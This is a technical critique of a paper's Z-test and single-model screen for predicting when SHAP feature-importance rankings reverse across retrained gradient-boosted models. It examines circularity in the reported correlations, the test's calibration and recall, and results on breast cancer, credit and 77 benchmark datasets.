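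For the running example, the analyst could write: "We trained five models that differed only in their random seed. Feature A's mean absolute SHAP value was 0.05 higher than feature B's on average (95% interval −0.004 to 0.104). B ranked higher in one of the five models (95% interval for its share of retrainings 1% to 72%). We chose this pair in advance and tested no others. We cannot tell from these five models which feature ranks higher." If the analyst had tested all 435 pairs, the Bonferroni-corrected interval for the gap would run from −0.24 to 0.34.

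## How well the test has predicted reversals in experiments

A Z-test is useful if its result in one set of models predicts how often later models will reverse the ranking of two features. Caraker and colleagues report a strong correlation between Z and the flip rate on many datasets, but they compute both from the same models. Their results support the normal formula for pairs with a clear gap and show that a cutoff of 1.96 misses most unstable pairs.

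### The correlation on the breast cancer data

The main experiment used 50 XGBoost models trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, each with 100 trees of depth 6. For each of the 435 feature pairs, Caraker and colleagues computed Z and the share of models that ranked the pair in the less common order. The correlation between the two was −0.89. It was −0.83 when they replaced SHAP with gain-based importance, which adds up how much each feature's splits improve the fit.

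Many of the 435 pairs have a Z far above 10 and no reversals, and these pairs could inflate the correlation. Leaving them out weakened the correlation considerably.

| Pairs included | Number of pairs | Correlation of Z with flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 435 | −0.89 |
| Z below 5 | 118 | −0.78 |
| Z below 3 | 74 | −0.61 |
| Z below 2 | 49 | −0.53 |
| Random numbers in place of attributions | 435 | −0.56 |

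The last row is a check for circularity. If D happens to be positive in most of the 50 models, its average tends to be far from zero, which raises Z, and few models are in the minority, which lowers the flip rate. The two are therefore correlated even when the attributions mean nothing. To measure this effect, Caraker and colleagues filled a table of 50 models and 30 features with random numbers and got a correlation of −0.56. (For normal data, theory gives about −0.60.)

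They then compare the squared correlations, 0.79 for the real data and 0.32 for the random numbers, and conclude that about 60% of the explained variance is genuine. But the random features are all tied, so their Z values are almost all below 3, while the real data include pairs with a Z far above 10. A fairer comparison uses only pairs in the same range. For pairs with a Z below 2, which the test is designed to flag, the correlation is −0.53 in the real data, close to the −0.50 or so that random numbers would give.

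The correlation at higher values of Z also largely follows from arithmetic. A Z of 10 from 50 models means an estimated signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 1.41. If the 50 differences are roughly normal, about 8% of them must have the opposite sign from their mean. That 8% describes differences the analyst already has, so the correlation of −0.89 mostly confirms that few pairs have very lopsided distributions of differences.

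### Testing the prediction on other models

A split-sample check would remove the circularity:

1. Randomly divide the 50 models into two groups of 25.
2. In the first group, compute Z and the SNR for every pair, and record which feature is ahead on average.
3. In the second group, count how many models reverse that order.
4. Compare the count with the first group's prediction, and repeat the procedure for many random divisions.

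With random numbers, the correlation between Z in one group and reversals in the other would be zero on average. If two features are tied, one leads in the first group only by chance, so about half of the second group would reverse the order. The formula Φ(−SNR) would typically predict 45%, which is slightly too low because the first group's average is never exactly zero.

The check would probably support the test for pairs with a large Z, since all 50 models come from one training procedure. Support is more doubtful for borderline pairs and small ensembles. The workflow of Caraker and colleagues applies the test to five models, so the most relevant check would compute Z from five models and count reversals in the other 45. For a tied pair, the formula would then typically predict a flip rate of 37%, when the true rate is 50%. A pair with an SNR of 0.5 reverses in 31% of retrainings, but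 it would still reach a Z of 1.96 in about 28% of five-model tests.

### Unstable pairs that the cutoff misses

In the breast cancer experiment, 168 of the 435 pairs were unstable by the usual criterion of a flip rate above 10%. (Other tables in the same paper give 162 and 180 for similar experiments.) The Z-test flagged 47 pairs, all of them unstable. Caraker and colleagues emphasise this precision of 100%, but the test missed 121 of the 168 unstable pairs (72%).

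These misses come from the low cutoff, not from having too few models. With 50 models, a Z of 1.96 corresponds to a flip rate of about 39%. To flag pairs with a flip rate above 10%, the cutoff would have to be about 9.1.

### Predicted and observed flip rates

A more informative check compares the formula's predicted flip rate with the observed rate. Caraker and colleagues did this for 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, grouped by SNR.

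| SNR | Number of pairs | Predicted flip rate | Observed flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 674 | 40.1% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 261 | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| 1.0 to 1.28 | 99 | 12.7% | 15.1% |
| 1.28 to 1.96 | 63 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 1.96 to 3.0 | 115 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 3.0 or more | 113 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The formula is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points when the SNR is above 0.5. All 228 pairs with an SNR above 1.96 had flip rates below 5%. Because the SNR and the flip rate again come from the same models, these results are evidence about the shape of D's distribution but don't test predictions for new models.

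For pairs with an SNR below 0.5, which make up half of all pairs, the formula predicts more than twice as many reversals as occurred. Caraker and colleagues call the formula "conservative" there but don't explain the error. Sampling error is too small to explain it. The minority share can't exceed one half, so chance lowers it for tied pairs, but with 20 to 50 models the average falls by only about six to nine percentage points. Differences that take only two values don't explain the error either, because a pair whose differences split 82 to 18 between those values has an SNR of about 0.83 and would be in the next group.

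Exact ties are a more likely cause. If a model never uses either of two weak features, both attributions are zero and neither feature ranks higher. Suppose this happens in 60% of models and the two orders are equally common in the rest. The average of D is then close to zero, so the formula predicts a flip rate near 50%, but each order occurs in only 20% of models. If ties left some pairs with no reversals and the formula were right for the others, about 370 of the 674 pairs would need to have no reversals.

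A dataset of handwritten digits gives some support for this explanation. Caraker and colleagues report that many of its feature pairs have both a Z and a flip rate near zero, because many pixels contribute almost nothing. With normal differences, a Z near zero would mean a flip rate near 50%. Lopsided differences could also produce this pattern if one feature is slightly ahead in most models and far behind in a few. Counting the exact ties and plotting D for some of these pairs would show which explanation is right.

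Caraker and colleagues also used the formula to predict how much whole rankings disagree. For two random models of the breast cancer data, they predicted that 26.8 pairs of features would be in opposite orders, but the average was 36.6. The error may come from how they applied the formula, because they added up the flip rates, q, instead of the chances that two models disagree, 2q(1 − q). Correcting this would close the gap if most of the disagreement comes from pairs with flip rates around 32%.

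A worst-case estimate based only on the correlations between features treats all features in a correlated group as tied. It implies disagreement on 34.6% of pairs, but the actual figure was 8.4%, so correlation alone greatly overstates the instability in these data.

Caraker and colleagues write in their code repository's README that "a 7-line nonparametric diagnostic outperforms the Gaussian formula by 2×". They don't define the diagnostic there or explain what improved by a factor of two, and the README's list of experiments doesn't include the comparison. A direct count of reversals would fit the description, since it needs only a few lines of code and doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed. It would also avoid the twofold error at low SNR. But a count would match the flip rate perfectly if both came from the same models, so the claim means little without a test on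 separate models.

### Other datasets, libraries and attribution methods

Caraker and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten more datasets with the same XGBoost settings. The last column gives the precision of their single-model screen, described below.

| Dataset | Features | Unstable pairs | Correlation of Z with flip rate | Screen precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 168 of 435 (39%) | −0.89 | 94% |
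| California housing | 8 | 1 of 28 (4%) | −0.99 | – |
| Diabetes | 10 | 15 of 45 (33%) | −0.89 | 50% |
| Wine | 13 | 24 of 78 (31%) | −0.81 | 100% |
| Heart disease | 13 | 27 of 78 (35%) | −0.91 | 100% |
| German credit | 20 | 47 of 190 (25%) | −0.90 | 67% |
| Adult income | 14 | 10 of 91 (11%) | −0.90 | – |
| Ames housing | 76 | 643 of 2,850 (23%) | −0.85 | 48% |
| Communities and crime | 126 | 2,975 of 7,875 (38%) | −0.88 | 67% |
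| Digits (0 or 1) | 64 | 572 of 2,016 (28%) | −0.42 | 58% |
| Iris (two classes) | 4 | 0 of 6 | – | – |

The correlation is stronger than −0.8 on nine of the ten datasets with unstable pairs. According to the README, the absolute correlation is above 0.89 "across all datasets", but the table contradicts this for at least four of them.

The digits dataset is the exception, with a correlation of −0.42. Caraker and colleagues suggest that restricting it to pairs with a Z below 5 would improve the correlation. This seems unlikely, because the pairs that cause the problem have a Z near zero, so the restriction would keep them. On the breast cancer data, the same restriction made the correlation weaker.

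Changing the boosting library made little difference. On the breast cancer data, the correlation was −0.90 with XGBoost, −0.90 with LightGBM and −0.89 with CatBoost, and the number of unstable pairs was between 160 and 183. Synthetic datasets with 100, 200 and 500 features gave correlations between −0.79 and −0.88.

The correlation was also strong in the less stable cases described earlier, at −0.93 for permutation importance (91% of pairs unstable, against 41% for TreeSHAP) and −0.87 for neural networks (87% unstable). But if the correlation is largely arithmetic, it should be strong for any method whose differences are roughly normal, so these results add little evidence that Z predicts reversals in new models. Caraker and colleagues, however, take them as confirmation that the test works for any attribution method.

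Caraker and colleagues suggest that TreeSHAP is steadier than permutation importance because it averages over many combinations of features. Another possible reason is that shuffling one of 30 overlapping features hardly increases the error, since the other features can make up for it. Most permutation scores would then be close to zero, and noise would determine their order. Caraker and colleagues suggest that rankings are less stable for neural networks because there are more equally good models and because KernelSHAP adds noise, although in their control experiment this noise was small compared with the variation between networks.

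### Screening pairs with a single model

The single-model screen of Caraker and colleagues avoids the cost of training several boosted tree models. For each feature, the analyst finds the share of trees that split on it at least once. If these shares are p₁ and p₂ for two features and the model has T trees, the statistic is

Z_split = |p₁ − p₂| / √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/T).

The screen flags a pair as potentially unstable if the statistic is below 1.96. For example, if one feature appears in 60 of 100 trees and another in 30, the statistic is 4.5, so the pair passes.

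The formula treats the trees as independent draws, but each tree in a boosted model depends on the earlier ones. For models without subsampling, Caraker and colleagues therefore replace T with a smaller effective number of trees, which is about 74 for 100 trees and a learning rate of 0.1. In their lemma, they assume that the correlation between successive trees is about equal to the learning rate. The sketch of its proof instead gives a correlation of about one minus the learning rate, or 0.9. With that value, the effective number would be about five, and the statistic in the example would fall from 4.5 to 1.0.

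A deeper problem is that a single model gives no information about how models vary. A large difference in split shares is evidence that this model relies more on the first feature, but a model trained with another seed could rely more on the second by just as much. Caraker and colleagues say that two interchangeable features have equal split shares, which is true on average over many models but not in every model.

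Their own theory of boosting predicts that when two tied features have a correlation of 0.9, the one used first will get about 84 of 100 splits and the other 16. Treating these as shares of trees gives a statistic of about 13, so the screen would pass the pair even though either feature is equally likely to rank first. Real models concentrate their splits less. In XGBoost models with a learning rate of 1, the measured ratio of splits between the two features at that correlation was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth, instead of the predicted 5.3. But a ratio of two is enough for a pair to pass, as in the example of 60 trees against 30.

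On the breast cancer data, the screen flagged 49 pairs, of which 46 were unstable (a precision of 94%). Across the whole dataset, 39% of pairs were unstable. The screen's recall, the share of unstable pairs it flagged, was only 27%. Of the 386 pairs it did not flag, 122 (32%) were unstable, so an analyst learns very little when a pair isn't flagged. Yet the recommended workflow treats single-model SHAP as reliable if the screen flags nothing.

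Precision was lower on five other datasets, at 48% to 67%. Caraker and colleagues attribute these values to datasets with many features, where each feature appears in few trees, but they include 50% on the diabetes data, which have ten features, and 67% on the German credit data, which have 20. On all five datasets, a flagged pair was still more likely to be unstable than a randomly chosen one. The screen can therefore be used to choose which pairs to test first, but not to justify skipping the others.

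The screen also needs split counts, which XGBoost and LightGBM provide. The importance scores that Caraker and colleagues took from CatBoost measure gain instead, so the cutoff doesn't apply to them. The researchers recommend the Z-test for CatBoost.

### Credit data

Caraker and colleagues illustrate the full workflow on three credit datasets. In one of them, the German credit data with 1,000 loans, the screen flagged the pair of job type and telephone ownership, with a statistic of 0.69. A Z of 0.64 from five models implies a flip rate of 39%, and two of the five models (40%) reversed the order. This agreement is weak evidence, because five models can only give a flip rate of 0%, 20% or 40%. The later 25 models could have provided a proper test, but they report only the flip rate of the models' consensus.

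The paper calls its consensus ranking defensible for regulatory reporting. The ranking places loan duration (0.44) just ahead of credit amount (0.43), but the paper gives no Z for that pair, so readers can't tell whether the order would survive retraining.

The Lending Club data, with 32,581 loans, serve as a check for false alarms. Three pairs of features had correlations of at least 0.5 (age and length of credit history, loan amount and its ratio to income, and interest rate and previous default). All three had a Z above 36, and none was unstable. The test was correct, but the attributions in each pair are so far apart that almost any test would have been. A more demanding check would use pairs that reverse in 2% to 5% of models.

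The Taiwanese credit card data are harder, because the bills for successive months have correlations of up to 0.95. Caraker and colleagues write that the screen flagged 4 of 10 pairs because their Z statistic was above 1.96, which reverses the usual rule. If this is a misprint, the four flagged pairs had similar split shares. If the rule was applied as written, the four had clearly different shares, and the other six were the ones to investigate. Readers can't tell which happened, because the paper gives no Z for any of these pairs and doesn't identify the ones that later proved unstable.

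The 16% flip rate for two of the monthly bills is also ambiguous. The paper presents it as the rate that remains after averaging 25 models, but 16% is exactly 4 out of 25, so it may be the flip rate of single models. In that case, it doesn't measure how well averaging works.

In a synthetic credit dataset, income and debt-to-income ratio had a correlation of 0.99 but swapped places in only 2 of 25 models (8%). That is below the 10% threshold for an unstable pair, yet the paper's introduction describes the order of these two features as a coin flip, and Caraker and colleagues still recommend reporting them as interchangeable.

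### How common unstable pairs are

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard benchmark collection. For each dataset, they trained 20 small XGBoost models, using 80% of the rows and columns for each tree. They computed mean absolute SHAP values on a fixed set of 500 cases and examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5.

Of the 77 datasets, 71 had at least one such pair, and 52 (68%, 95% confidence interval 56% to 77%) had at least one unstable pair. The share with an unstable pair was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more. Part of this increase occurs because datasets with more features have more pairs, and one unstable pair is enough for a dataset to be counted.

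The survey counts a dataset as unstable even if the only pair of features that reverses is in 60th and 61st place and the top feature is the same in all 20 models. It therefore did not measure how often the top feature changes, although the paper's introduction says that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets.

Caraker and colleagues also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because the survey's criterion of at least 3 reversals in 20 models detects only 32% of pairs with a true flip rate of 10%. They estimate the true prevalence at 75% to 85% but don't explain how they derived that range.

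The 68% share of datasets could be too high or too low. The test's low power means it can miss unstable pairs, but a dataset can also be counted because of a single false alarm. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% counts as unstable 7.5% of the time. With 20 such pairs that behaved independently, a dataset would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance would be lower for real pairs because they share the same models, but datasets with hundreds of correlated pairs could still easily have one. A second set of 20 models for each dataset would show how many of the pairs counted as unstable were false alarms.

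The survey gives a similar figure for healthcare, where 6 of 9 datasets had an unstable pair. But one of the nine is about software defects, not healthcare, and with so few datasets the true share could be anywhere from about a third to nearly 90%.

### Independent evidence

What the paper calls a replication study compares its own 50 breast cancer models with rankings that it says other researchers have published. It reports flip rates of 28% to 48% for four feature pairs that the literature treats as stable, but it doesn't name the publications. These rates are evidence that single-model rankings of these features are unreliable, but the comparison doesn't test whether the Z-test predicts reversals.

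Another paper by Caraker and colleagues, on first-mover bias, adds evidence that averaging helps. On the breast cancer data, they report a ranking stability of 0.376 for the best single model, about 0.86 for retraining with new seeds and averaging, and 0.925 for their ensemble method.

Hwang and colleagues, an independent group, also found that retraining changes SHAP explanations. Their work supports the claim that rankings can reverse, but they didn't examine whether Z predicts which pairs will reverse. As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated the Z-test or its calibration. The code for the original experiments is public and runs on a laptop, so another group could run the split-sample check with little effort.
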